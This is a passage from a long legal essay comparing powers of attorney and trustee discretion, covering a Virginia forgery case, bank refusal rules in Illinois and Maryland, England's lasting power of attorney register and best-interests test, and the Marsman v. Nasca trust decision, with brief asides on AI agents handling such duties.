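A couple in Bolivia owned several investment properties in Virginia and let a brother-in-law, Carlos Camacho, live in one of them. In 2016 they signed notarised powers of attorney that let him manage and rent out two of the properties. Camacho later wrote a new first page that let him borrow against one property, and attached the notarised signature page from the other property's document. In 2020 he used the altered document to get a $750,000 loan from Harwood, a lender, to refinance an earlier fraudulent loan. Harwood's lawyer examined the title, read the document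 and thought it was properly notarised. Camacho also signed a certification that it was valid. The couple knew nothing until he emailed them an apology in November 2021.

Under the uniform act, Harwood would probably have kept its claim on the property. But when Virginia's legislature adopted section 119, it deleted the word "purportedly" and withdrew the section's protection where the principal's signature is forged. The court relied on the deletion. No notary had seen the couple sign this document, so it wasn't acknowledged and the loan was void. The lender couldn't rely on the certification, because that protection also requires an acknowledged document, or on apparent authority, which in Virginia can't expand what a written power of attorney allows.

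The couple still lost $148,759. They had taken over payments on the loan to stop a foreclosure, and the court held that they couldn't recover the money because they had paid voluntarily. Camacho pleaded guilty to forgery and embezzlement but died on the day of his sentencing.

Lenders dislike the decision. The law firm Woods Rogers, in *When Good Faith Is Not Enough*, calls it "especially troubling" because Virginia generally requires lenders to accept acknowledged documents and now makes them pay for forgeries they couldn't detect. Harwood has appealed to the state's supreme court. According to the Virginia Bankers Association's *Agenda VBA Government Relations Committee* (2026), legislators have postponed until the 2027 session the association's bill to restore the protection.

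Virginia's rule on forgery seems better to me than the uniform act's. The owners had no way of guarding against a document they had never seen, whereas the lender could have contacted them before lending $750,000. Woods Rogers now advises lenders to do that where feasible. Virginia's rule will mean more questions and delays for honest agents, and contacting the principal won't settle much when the principal has dementia.

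### Refusals and fraud screening in Illinois and Maryland

Illinois changed its power of attorney act to set more specific limits on refusals, which had been frequent, especially by financial institutions (Bart and Neiburger, 2026, *Reasonable and Unreasonable Causes for Third Parties To Refuse To Honor*). Since 1 January 2025, a bank can't reject the state's official form merely because it is old, because it isn't the bank's own form, or because the agent is an organisation. The last rule would matter to a provider that agreed to serve as someone's agent.

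The same reform gave banks a long list of permitted reasons to refuse. They may refuse, for example, if they have filed a suspicious activity report about the principal or agent, or reasonably believe that the agent is committing fraud. Another reason was that the agent wouldn't supply a copy certified by a lawyer, a court or a government body. In 2026 the legislature passed HB 4462 to remove that reason and a similar one about a certificate from the principal's lawyer, since either demand could stall an honest agent for weeks. The bill would keep the provision for the agent's own certification.

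From a bank's point of view, compulsory acceptance weakens fraud screening. A clerk may be the only outsider who notices that a nephew is emptying an account, and the clerk will be slower to object if a wrongful refusal could get the bank sued. The danger is real. *Testimony Offered to the Senate Banking and Insurance and Aging and Youth* (Cimakasky, Greenaway and Martel, 2024), given for Pennsylvania's banks and credit unions, includes misuse of powers of attorney among the forms of elder financial exploitation.

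The reply is that, despite the duty to accept, a bank that thinks Daniel is stealing from Ruth can already report him and refuse. It can presumably also hold any payment it would have held if Ruth had requested it herself. The drafters consulted the American Bankers Association, and although bankers and insurers feared conflicts with their own regulations, nobody identified a specific one. Section 122 gives those regulations priority anyway. I find this mostly convincing, but reporting a customer's nephew to the authorities is a big step for a clerk who only feels uneasy.

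Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Ch. 511* (2026), banks can delay or deny a single payment that they reasonably believe would result in exploitation. The law firm Gordon Feinblatt notes in its *Maryland Legal Alert for Financial Services* that this applies even when an agent under a power of attorney orders the payment, and that the bank must then send written notice. Holding one payment does less harm than rejecting the whole document, because Daniel can keep paying the care home while someone looks into the $50,000 for his kitchen. Banks can misuse this power too. In the New York State Bar Association's *Elder #7* (2020), elder-law lawyers opposed a similar New York proposal, objecting that it gave banks broad discretion to hold transactions even on guardianship and trust accounts.

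### Checking a register instead of a document

A bank in England and Wales can often check a power of attorney online instead of relying on paper. The Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, keeps a register of lasting powers of attorney (LPAs), the local kind of durable power. Its online service, "Use an LPA", lets the donor or an attorney create a 13-character access code to give to the bank. The bank enters the code and the donor's surname on a companion site, "View an LPA". According to the government's page *View lasting power of attorney*, the bank can then see whether the LPA is still valid and registered, who the attorneys are, how they must make decisions and any restrictions the donor set.

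Each code lasts 30 days, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*. Today's Wills and Probate's *STEP explains purpose of View an LPA* reports that the bank must also give its name, which the service records with the date so that the donor and attorneys can see who has viewed the power of attorney.

Camacho's trick would have failed against this system. He could have swapped the first page of his own copy, but the lender would have read the terms from the register. A bank that checked the register would also see a revocation once the office had recorded it, even if nobody had told the bank.

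However, the service covers only LPAs registered since the start of 2016 and excludes the older enduring powers. A bank that downloads a summary and relies on it for years is again trusting an old document. A valid entry also doesn't show whether the attorney is stealing. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives an 85% satisfaction rate for "Use an LPA", but that doesn't measure how often banks still refuse a valid code.

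A register could work better still for AI agents. A bank's computer could check Ruth's entry before every payment, so a revocation would take effect at the next check instead of when the news reached the right clerk. The check also wouldn't depend on the threat of perjury. But the bank would first have to give the AI agent access, and section 120 doesn't require this, because an agent under the act must be a person. Banks already restrict such access, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect that the growing use of AI agents could lead to litigation. The draft AI AGENT Act would address whether platforms must admit them.

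## Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales: best interests, registration and abuse

In England and Wales, Ruth would sign a lasting power of attorney (LPA). The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs both kinds, one for property and money and one for health and welfare. English law sets a different test for Daniel's hard decisions than the American uniform act does. The Office of the Public Guardian keeps the register of LPAs and investigates complaints about attorneys.

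### The best-interests test

Anyone who decides for a person without capacity must decide in that person's best interests. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but section 4 sets out a procedure. If Ruth has dementia and Daniel is wondering whether to sell her house, he has to:

- consider all the relevant circumstances he knows about, and not decide merely from her age, appearance or condition
- ask whether she is likely to regain the capacity to decide for herself, and when
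- involve her in the decision as far as he reasonably can
- consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her
- take into account the views of her carers, anyone she named for the purpose and others interested in her welfare, if it is practicable and appropriate to consult them

Daniel complies if he takes these steps and reasonably believes that selling the house is in Ruth's best interests, even if a judge would have kept it.

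According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the best interests test is objective and not one of substituted judgment. No factor has priority over another, so on that reading Ruth's own opinion about her house is one of several factors to consider.

The Supreme Court gave more weight to the person's own wishes and feelings in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), its first case under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. David James, a professional musician in his late sixties, had spent months on a ventilator and could no longer make decisions about his treatment. His hospital asked for a declaration that doctors could lawfully withhold three invasive treatments, including cardiopulmonary resuscitation, if he got worse. The doctors all thought he shouldn't have them, but his family disagreed because he had pulled through every infection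 so far and plainly enjoyed their visits. The trial judge refused the declaration, but the Court of Appeal granted it after James deteriorated sharply. He died ten days later.

One appeal judge had held that James's wishes must give way to his medical interests. Another would have resolved any doubt by asking what a reasonable person would want. Lady Hale rejected both approaches, and the other four justices agreed with her. She wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", and that a recovery is worth having if the patient himself would find the resulting life worthwhile. But his wishes don't automatically decide the outcome, since "we cannot always have what we want". The court upheld the declaration because of the new medical evidence.

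Lady Hale agreed with the explanatory notes that the Act doesn't use substituted judgment, though she found a "strong element" of it in the best-interests test. Daniel still has to weigh everything and make the choice, but the wishes he considers must be the ones Ruth actually has or had, however eccentric, not those of a sensible woman of her age. In Lady Hale's simplest example, if two meals are equally nutritious, it can't be in a patient's best interests to serve the one they dislike.

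### When the two standards lead to different acts

The American duty to put the principal's known expectations first usually leads to the same decision as the English best interests test. The two can differ when the principal's earlier wishes conflict with what would make the principal comfortable now.

Suppose Ruth always wanted to keep her house for life because her father built it. She now lives in a basic care home and no longer recognises the house in photographs. Selling it would pay for a better home with a garden, and she is visibly happier outdoors. In a US state with the uniform act, Daniel should keep the house if her expectation was reasonable and he knows about it. In England he has to weigh her old wish against the daily pleasure she would get from a garden, and he would probably be right to sell. An American court could reach the same result, but only by first finding her expectation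 unreasonable.

The main argument for substituted judgment is that it is Ruth's house and Ruth's life. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes the standard as a way of respecting the autonomy a patient used to have. It also points out that medicine often offers no single best option, only trade-offs that different people would make differently. The same is true of money, since no expert can work out how much comfort Ruth should give up to keep the house in the family. That depends on how much she cares about each.

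Defenders of best interests can reply that Ruth may have changed since she made the plan, and that the present Ruth has to live in the care home. As Lady Hale observed of James, a person's earlier views might well have changed under the strain of their present situation. A more practical argument is that "She would have wanted me to have it" is easy to claim and hard to disprove once she can't answer. Some attorneys who say this are probably sincere, but *The dos and don'ts of attorney gifting*, from the law firm Blake Morgan, describes the belief as a common justification from attorneys who have made unauthorised transfers.

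The practical argument seems stronger for money than for medicine, because the attorney is often the person who would receive the gift. It supports strict rules about gifts more than it supports overriding Ruth's wishes about her house, since Daniel may have nothing to gain from that decision either way.

### How well relatives predict a person's choices

Substituted judgment also assumes that the person deciding can tell what the other would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies that tested this for medical treatment. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations where they couldn't decide, such as a coma after a stroke, and each patient's surrogate, usually a relative, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68%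 of the time, while random guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right.

Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

A year later, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions of what patients would want with those of a very crude rule. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both scores were higher than the earlier 68%, probably because the scenarios suitable for this comparison were easier. The rule used no information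 about the individual patient, so on these questions knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no measurable advantage.

Researchers have since tried to do better with AI. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports on three models trained with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation, and all three were more accurate than the person's own partner. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, now an old model, could predict about 70% of people's treatment choices from a small sample of their answers.

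*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more personal version that further trains a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and other records. Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the records show what the patient wanted, the family can read them directly. If they don't, the model's answer will still sound like the patient but will be a guess based on other people. Training also strips out context, such as whether a remark was a joke. She would rather have AI find the patient's relevant statements and quote them with the date and source.

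For an attorney in England, Marchegiani's version looks like the better tool. Section 4 already obliges Daniel to consider what Ruth wrote, and ten years of her emails may be more than he could read. He would still do the weighing himself. A prediction could also be useful if he treats it as one piece of evidence. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI predictors to improve best-interests decisions.

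Relatives may not want to hand the decision to a predictor in any case. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen.

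All these studies concern medical treatment, and nearly all the scenarios in the 2006 review involved keeping a patient alive. Daniel might predict Ruth's financial choices better, since he can look at what she did with her money for years. But he might do worse, because some answers would make him richer.

### Registration and the certificate provider

An American agent can usually start work as soon as the principal signs, without registering the document with a public office, but Daniel can't use an LPA until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. In the year to March 2026, the office received almost 1.6 million applications and took an average of 45 working days to process them, against a target of 40.

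Registration can catch a defective form, but it doesn't test whether Daniel is honest. Before registration, Ruth also needs a certificate provider, an independent person who signs a statement in the LPA. The provider must have known her personally for at least two years or have relevant professional skills, as a doctor or solicitor would. Daniel, his relatives and Ruth's relatives can't take this role. The provider confirms that Ruth understands the document's purpose and how much authority it gives, and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make her sign. Ruth can also name people who must receive notice before registration so that they can object.

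A certificate provider who talks to Ruth alone may well discover that her nephew is bullying her into signing, but can't protect her from a nephew who means well in 2026 and starts taking her money when his business fails in 2032. The check is still worth copying for AI agents, because if Ruth connected one to her savings today, probably nobody independent would ask her whether she understood what she had allowed.

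### Why a donor can't authorise larger gifts

An English donor can tighten the statutory limits on gifts but can't loosen them, and so has much less choice than Helen had under the American act. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Giving gifts*, updated on 25 February 2026, explains these limits, which are in section 12 of the Act. An attorney may make a gift to a person only on a customary occasion, such as a birthday, a wedding or Eid, and only if that person is related to or connected with the donor. The attorney may also give to charities that the donor supported or might have supported. The value of every gift must be reasonable for the size of the donor's estate.

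The Office of the Public Guardian sets no fixed cap on gifts like the American one, and gives no figure for a reasonable gift. It expects attorneys to consider the donor's income, life expectancy, likely care costs, past habits and will. This makes the rule hard to apply for an attorney deciding whether £500 is too much, and even harder to apply with software.

An attorney has no power to lend the donor's money to anyone, with or without interest. Giving away a house, or a share in one, almost certainly needs permission from the Court of Protection, which deals with the affairs of people who lack capacity. *OPG's updated guidance on gifts by attorneys* (2026), from the law firm Ashfords, adds inheritance tax planning to the list, even when it uses only the annual exemptions. The court tolerates very small excesses over an attorney's authority without an application, but only if the estate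 is worth more than £325,000 and the other circumstances are suitable.

Donors have tried to use written instructions to authorise gifts that section 12 forbids. In a 2019 case on several LPAs, Judge Hilder held that a donor can't instruct an attorney to make such a gift, because the instruction could stop the attorney from acting in the donor's best interests. A donor may express the same wish as a preference, which the attorney must consider but needn't follow. Payments to support someone are different from gifts, and an attorney may be able to continue them if the donor can still afford them and either had an obligation to that person or had shown a wish to provide support.

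Helen's case would have a different outcome in England, where Carol's £50,000 kitchen would be well outside her powers as attorney. Even the £10,000 that Helen used to give each child at Christmas would be doubtful. Christmas is a customary occasion, but the amount may no longer be reasonable now that Helen's care costs far more than her pension.

This strictness makes things harder for people like Douglas, the client in Whitton's example who wanted his wife to keep evening things out among their three children. In England she could give them ordinary presents, but she would probably have to apply to the Court of Protection to help one of them with a deposit on a house. In most such cases the Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity, then investigates whether the gift is in the donor's best interests. That is a lot of procedure for something the couple did for years without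 asking anyone, but it provides an independent check on an attorney who has misread the donor or is lying about them.

### Attorneys file no routine accounts, but deputies do

If Ruth loses capacity without having made an LPA, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy, who might well be Daniel, to manage her money. He would make many of the same decisions as an attorney, under the same best-interests test but with much closer supervision.

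| | Attorney under an LPA | Court-appointed deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The donor | The Court of Protection |
| Routine accounts | None, though they must keep records | A report every year to the Office of the Public Guardian |
| Insurance against misuse | None required | A security bond, in most cases |
| Supervision | Only if someone raises a concern | Continuous, with visits and guidance |
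| Number in March 2026 | 10,620,245 registered powers, including older enduring powers | 64,456 deputyships |

In the annual report, the deputy has to explain their decisions and how they managed the person's affairs, including any gifts. In 2025–26 the Office of the Public Guardian received these reports an average of 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within its target of 40. It took 22 working days to review them, against a target of 15, which it blamed on staffing and a growing caseload. Ruth would pay for the supervision out of her own money.

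The bond is a form of insurance. If Daniel as deputy gives away £30,000 without authority, the court can order the insurer to repay Ruth, even if Daniel has spent the money. The insurer then pursues Daniel for it.

The usual justification for the difference is that Ruth chose her attorney but not her deputy, though that matters less once she can no longer dismiss the attorney. A better explanation is probably the number of registered powers. There are about 165 for every deputyship, and an office that falls behind on tens of thousands of annual reports couldn't read millions of them.

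If an AI agent kept the accounts, other software could check them first and flag payments that look odd, leaving far less for a person to read.

### What the investigation figures show

Because the Office of the Public Guardian doesn't receive routine accounts, it relies on other people to report problems. Anyone can raise a concern, and if the case falls within its powers, the office can require the attorney to produce information and documents. In England, Helen's son Mark, who couldn't demand Carol's records under the uniform act, could have asked the office to look at them without paying for a lawsuit.

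The office's figures for the year to March 2026 cover concerns about deputies as well as attorneys:

| | 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 13,183, up 17% in a year |
| Directed to other services | 9,538 |
| Accepted for investigation | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,982 |
| Average time to conclude | 198 working days, against a target of 70 |
| Led to Court of Protection action | 13% |
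| Resolved in another way, such as asking for revised accounts later | 5% |
| No further action | 82% |

If the percentages apply to the closed cases, about 390 investigations led to court action, or roughly one for every 27,000 of the 10.6 million registered powers. This low ratio isn't a rate of abuse, because neither figure measures what such a rate would require.

The 10.6 million is too large a denominator, because many people register two LPAs, one of each kind, and many donors are healthy, signed as a precaution and still run their own affairs. A better denominator would be the number of powers that attorneys are using for someone who can no longer check on them, but the annual figures don't include it. If one registered power in ten were being used this way, the rate would be ten times as high.

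The 390 cases are also a poor count of abuse, mostly because they include only what somebody noticed and reported. In one case the Office of the Public Guardian describes, a local authority suspected that attorneys were neglecting a donor and making large gifts from the donor's money. The attorneys refused to produce accounts, so the office got the evidence from the banks. The donor was in debt and had suffered serious injuries, and the court revoked both LPAs. Carol, by contrast, paid the care home on time. An attorney who steals from someone with plenty of money but keeps paying the bills is probably much less likely to attract attention.

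According to *Investigations at OPG* (2026), a post on the office's blog, only about a third of the previous year's concerns were within its legal powers. The office investigates on behalf of donors who lack capacity, and its oversight ends when the donor dies. An heir who discovers that money is missing while settling the estate has to go to the police or the civil courts.

The 82% combines cases with no evidence of wrongdoing and cases in which the investigation itself solved the problem, so it doesn't mean that four in five complaints were groundless. In one case, a care home served an eviction notice over unpaid fees. The investigator found no abuse, but the attorneys felt overwhelmed by having to decide whether to sell the donor's house. With some help they arranged to defer the payment, the donor stayed in the care home, and the office closed the case with no further action. The 82%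 figure doesn't show that the attorneys had failed in this case or that the safeguard had worked.

Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Concerns rose by 17%, but the office accepted slightly fewer for investigation than the year before, partly because it now filters them more strictly. When care fees go unpaid, it now asks the attorneys to deal with the problem before it considers a full investigation.

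The figures are much better evidence of how well the safeguard works than of how common abuse is. Investigations took an average of 198 working days, or more than nine months, up from 138 working days a year earlier. An attorney who takes £2,000 a month could take another £18,000 in that time. The office assesses the immediate risk within two working days in 97% of cases, and can ask the court to suspend an attorney and freeze the donor's accounts. But it accepted 663 more cases than it closed, and had 3,224 open at the end of March. At last year's pace, clearing those alone would take 13 months. The office is hiring investigators and testing AI tools to help them, so the delays may shrink.

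### American evidence on financial exploitation

Surveys can detect abuse that complaint figures miss because nobody reported it. Peterson, Burnes and colleagues (2014) questioned a random sample of 4,156 people aged 60 or over in New York State for *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults*. They found that 2.7% had experienced financial exploitation in the past year and 4.7% at some point. The risk was higher for poorer people, those who needed help with everyday tasks, and those who lived with more people other than a spouse.

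Those percentages include theft, coercion and impersonation by anyone, and even household members not paying their share of expenses, so they don't measure abuse by agents under powers of attorney. The survey also covered only cognitively intact people living in the community, which excluded anyone with advanced dementia whose agent controls everything. The rate among such people could be much higher, since they can't protect themselves, or lower, since many of them have an agent who protects them from everyone else.

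Banks notice some victims whom surveys miss. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an analysis of the reports that financial firms file when they suspect someone is exploiting an older customer. Firms filed 63,500 of these in 2017, about four times as many as in 2013. The average loss was around $50,000 when the victim knew the suspect and $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger. This fits the idea that people with trusted access can take more before anyone stops them. But the reports record suspicions, not proven cases, and part of the increase may come from banks paying more attention. A suspect the victim knows may also be a neighbour or paid carer with no legal authority.

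There is good evidence that older people lose money to those around them, but very little on how often an agent takes it by misusing a power of attorney. A better estimate would need an audit of a random sample of powers in active use, whether or not anyone had complained. England and Wales could do this more easily than most places because the Office of the Public Guardian already has a register from which to draw the sample.

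## Marsman v. Nasca: how courts review a trustee's discretion

English investigators usually hear about an attorney because money has gone missing or a bill has gone unpaid. A trustee can also harm a beneficiary by keeping the money safe but unspent. The accounts will add up, but the beneficiary may still lose her home. A court may then have to decide whether a trustee with wide discretion was careful or merely stingy, as the Massachusetts Appeals Court did in *Marsman v. Nasca* (1991), in an opinion by Judge Dreben.

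### Cappy Marsman's trust

Sara Marsman, a wealthy woman from Wellesley, died in 1971. She had managed all the money in her marriage to her second husband, Cappy, a riding instructor. Her will put a third of what remained of her estate in trust for him and gave him all the income. The trustee could also pay Cappy capital, in "sole and uncontrolled discretion", for his "comfortable support and maintenance", after considering his other sources of support. When Cappy died, whatever was left would go to a trust for Sara's daughter, Sally, and her family. The trustee, James Farr, had been Sara's lawyer since about 1948 and had drafted the will.

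The trust held about $65,600. Cappy also owned the couple's house, worth $29,000. In 1972 he lost his job because of his age, married again, and borrowed $4,000 against the house to pay bills. Farr knew about the loan because the bank wrote to him. Cappy's income the next year was $3,441, including $2,116 from the trust.

In February 1974, Cappy told Farr that he really needed money. Farr replied that the will seemed to allow a payment of capital, enclosed a cheque for $300 and asked him to explain in writing why he needed support. Cappy didn't, and he never asked for money again. The $300 was less than 0.5 per cent of the trust.

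That autumn, several of Cappy's cheques bounced. He and Sally agreed that she would pay the mortgage, property taxes, insurance and major repairs, and get the house when he died. Farr drew up the deed. Farr knew that Cappy was giving Sally the house so that he could keep living there, but didn't mention that the trust could pay the same bills. Cappy was grateful and, according to his new wife, Margaret, thought Farr was "great".

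Farr paid out no more capital until Cappy entered a nursing home in 1983. When Cappy died in 1987, the trust still held more than $80,000. Sally had died too, so the house belonged to her widower, Richard Marlette. He had Farr send Margaret a notice to leave, and she sued.

### What the court decided

Farr argued that he had no duty to learn about Cappy's finances, and that Cappy could ask for capital only in "extraordinary circumstances". The court found nothing in the will to support this. A trustee can't judge what someone needs for comfortable support without finding out what they have and what they spend. In an earlier Massachusetts case, *Old Colony Trust Co. v. Rodd*, the court held that it was inadequate for a trustee to send every beneficiary a questionnaire but not follow up incomplete answers. Farr hadn't even sent a questionnaire. If he had used sound judgment, he would have paid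 Cappy enough to keep the house.

The trial judge had ordered Marlette to give the house to Margaret. Dreben reversed that order because Marlette and Sally had paid the bills for years as agreed and hadn't known that Farr was in breach. Instead, the money Farr should have paid Cappy would go from the trust to Cappy's estate before Sally's family received the rest. The trial court still had to work out the amount.

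Farr himself owed nothing, because Sara's will freed any trustee from liability except for "willful neglect or default". The trial judge had refused to apply this exculpation clause because Farr had written it, but the Appeals Court enforced it. Nobody had shown that he abused Sara's confidence to get it into the will, and the court didn't think he had acted in bad faith or with reckless indifference. The ruling seems generous to a lawyer who didn't investigate Cappy's needs for over a decade.

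Massachusetts has since moved the burden of proof to the trustee. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 1008. Exculpation of trustee*, a clause drafted by the trustee may be invalid unless the trustee proves that the settlor was adequately told about it. Farr testified that he had discussed the clause with Sara, but today he would have to prove that he had adequately informed her. *Armitage v Nurse* deals with the limits on even a clause that the settlor understood.

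### When a court will overrule a trustee

A court doesn't ask how much it would have paid. The Wisconsin Statutes' *701.0814 Discretionary powers; tax savings* (2023) makes this explicit: a court can't find an abuse of discretion merely because it would have decided differently. American courts generally intervene only if the trustee:

- acts in bad faith, for instance by lying about what the trust can afford
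- has an improper motive, such as spite
- never exercises any judgment, for instance by leaving requests unanswered
- decides without finding out about the beneficiary's circumstances
- makes a decision outside the bounds of reasonableness

A judge applying the reasonableness test reviews the trustee's decision itself. The other tests concern how the trustee reached it, so a judge can apply them without deciding how much the beneficiary should have received.

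Section 50 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, limits courts to preventing a trustee from misinterpreting or abusing a discretion. Section 814 of the *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model state law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, requires a trustee to act in good faith, follow the trust's terms and purposes, and consider the beneficiaries' interests, even if the document calls the trustee's discretion "absolute", "sole" or "uncontrolled". According to the official comment, a grant of discretion creates a range within which the trustee may act, and broader wording widens it.

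States disagree about how far the word "absolute" widens a trustee's discretion. The older Restatement (Second) removes the requirement to act reasonably, though the trustee must still use judgment and have a proper motive. The Restatement (Third) keeps the requirement but gives the trustee more latitude. The Delaware Code's *§ 3315. Trustee's exercise of discretion* (2025) requires Delaware courts to follow the older version.

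An AI agent could meet the duty to inquire more easily than Farr could. With access to Cappy's account, it could have noticed the first bounced cheque the same day. A court could see from the agent's log what it had checked, but the log would be less help in judging whether the agent had weighed Cappy's needs sensibly.

### Why so many trusts mention health, education, maintenance and support

Many American trusts limit payments to the beneficiary's "health, education, maintenance and support", largely for tax reasons. Suppose a widow is both trustee and beneficiary of a $2 million trust that her husband created. If she can pay herself whatever she likes, section 2041 of the Internal Revenue Code includes the whole $2 million in her taxable estate when she dies. If she can pay herself only for those four purposes, that power doesn't bring the trust into her estate. Tax lawyers call such a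 limit an ascertainable standard. Section 814 of the Uniform Trust Code adds one automatically, with some exceptions, when a trustee could otherwise pay themselves freely, unless the trust document expressly rejects it.

*Discretionary Distribution Standards* (Warnick, Cooper and Schroer, 2010) advises lawyers to copy the tax code's exact words, because courts differ on whether variations qualify. It also notes that lawyers often use these words where they don't reflect what the client wants. A settlor like Sara, whose trustee is independent, doesn't need them for this tax purpose.

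A standard also gives a court something to measure a trustee's payments against. Without the words "comfortable support", the court would have had little but its own opinion to judge the $300 cheque by. "Support" usually means keeping up the beneficiary's accustomed way of life. Under the Restatement (Third), it covers regular mortgage payments, property taxes and insurance, as well as the person's usual holidays and gifts to family. Cappy's accustomed way of life was the one he had led before he became a beneficiary, when he and Sara entertained often and he bought his clothes at one of the finest men's shops in Wellesley. The cheque and an income of $3,441 fell far short of that.

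Other wording sets different limits on the trustee's discretion. "Happiness" is so broad that it protects the trustee against claims by later beneficiaries over almost any payment the trust can afford. If the standard is "emergency", the trustee can pay only in an emergency, and only as much as is needed to relieve it.

The same applies to instructions for an AI agent. If Ruth asks it to spend what she needs to go on living as she does now, someone can check its decisions against her past bank statements. They would have no such standard to check against if she told it only to use its best judgment.

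### One request under two wordings

Suppose Ruth's late brother left $300,000 in trust for her, with the remainder going to his daughter. Ruth's roof leaks. She asks the trustee for $15,000 to replace it, and the trustee refuses.

| Why the trustee refuses | The trust is for Ruth's "support" | The trustee has "sole and absolute discretion", with no standard |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee dislikes Ruth | The court intervenes | The court intervenes |
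| The trustee never looked into her finances | The court intervenes | The court probably intervenes |
| The trustee checked and found that she has $90,000 in savings | The refusal probably stands | The refusal stands |
| The trustee checked and found that she has $3,000, but wants to save the money in case she needs care later | The court probably intervenes | The refusal probably stands |

The trust's wording matters most when the trustee wants to save for Ruth's future care. In *Rodd*, the trustee of a support trust gave much the same reason, and the court replied that possible illness in old age doesn't justify "a persistent policy of niggardliness". But if Ruth's brother gave the trustee absolute discretion, an honest choice between paying for a roof now and saving for care later is the kind of decision he left to the trustee.

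Her savings matter because the trustee may have to consider her other resources, as Sara's will required. If a document doesn't address this, the Restatement (Third) requires the trustee to consider them, while the Restatement (Second) suggests that the trustee can ignore them. Warnick and colleagues found that some courts don't make beneficiaries sell assets before they receive anything, while others expect them to use up everything they have.

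In a few states, a court might not overturn a trustee's refusal even if the trustee never looked into Ruth's finances. Mississippi's *Relative to exercise of powers over discretionary and other interests* limits review of a purely discretionary decision to dishonesty, improper motive or a failure to act when the trustee had a duty to. A beneficiary with a support interest can also challenge a decision as unreasonable. In New Hampshire, even a written standard may give a beneficiary little extra protection, since the New Hampshire General Court's *564-B:8-814 Discretionary Powers; Tax Savings* treats any interest that depends on the trustee's discretion as "a mere expectancy".

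Even if Ruth wins, she might not get a roof. If the trustee never considered her request, the court can simply order the trustee to consider it. The trustee may then refuse again, this time for a reason the court would uphold.

### The duty to inform and report

Beneficiaries can challenge only the decisions they know about, so Section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code requires trustees to keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed and to answer requests promptly. Trustees must send every beneficiary who could currently receive money a yearly report that lists the trust's property, debts, income and spending, including the trustee's pay. Other beneficiaries, such as Ruth's niece, get the report if they ask. They are in a stronger position than Helen's son Mark, who could see his sister's records under the power of attorney only by going to court.

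States can weaken this duty. The Ad Hoc Massachusetts Uniform Trust Code Committee, which adapted the code for that state, removed the provision that prevented settlors from waiving the duty. Courts may still resist a complete waiver. In a case excerpted in CALI's *Duty to Account and Inform*, an open casebook chapter, the judge accepted that a trust might excuse formal accounts, but he wouldn't read such a term to mean that the beneficiary, Berdena Raak, could never find out what had happened to her money.

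Cappy did receive accounts and approved them, which would normally have made it harder to sue. The court disregarded his approval because he hadn't known that the trust could pay for his house. An account lists what the trustee spent but doesn't show what the beneficiary could have asked for. Margaret learned of this right only after Cappy's death, from another lawyer. The opinion also quotes a trustees' handbook that calls it "an unsafe procedure" to rely on signed accounts that no court has approved. Someone named Farr, apparently the same man, had revised that handbook in 1962.

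An AI agent's activity log would have the same gap unless it also recorded the requests the agent turned down and the options the agent didn't mention.

### Surcharge and removal

Section 1002 of the code sets a trustee's surcharge much as the power of attorney act set what Carol owed Helen, except that the trustee owes their profit from the breach if it exceeds the loss. Surcharge is less necessary when a trustee has paid out too little, because the money is usually still in the trust. The court can order the trust to pay the shortfall, as it did for Cappy's estate, which leaves less for the people next in line.

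Removing a trustee protects the beneficiary from then on. In Massachusetts, a court can remove a trustee for a serious breach, or for persistent failure to run the trust effectively if removal would best serve the beneficiaries. It can also cut the trustee's pay. A new trustee in 1975 could have started paying Cappy's household bills twelve years before he died, which would have helped him more than any later award to his estate. But Cappy would have had to ask for a new trustee, and he was happy with Farr.

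### Whether review comes too late

Cappy asked for help in 1974, and the Appeals Court ruled in 1991, four years after his death. Margaret had to pay her own legal fees. Trustees can usually charge their proper expenses to the trust, so a beneficiary who sues may help pay for both sides. If a lawsuit would cost $30,000, Ruth won't bring one over a $15,000 roof, even if the trustee had bad reasons.

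Courts can take years to decide even an urgent complaint. In *Sargent v. Sargent*, a Rhode Island case, two beneficiaries renewed their request to remove the trustee in May 2007. By September, a court-appointed guardian had reported that the trustee arbitrarily denied one of them money for his health, maintenance and support. The court issued its decision in 2009.

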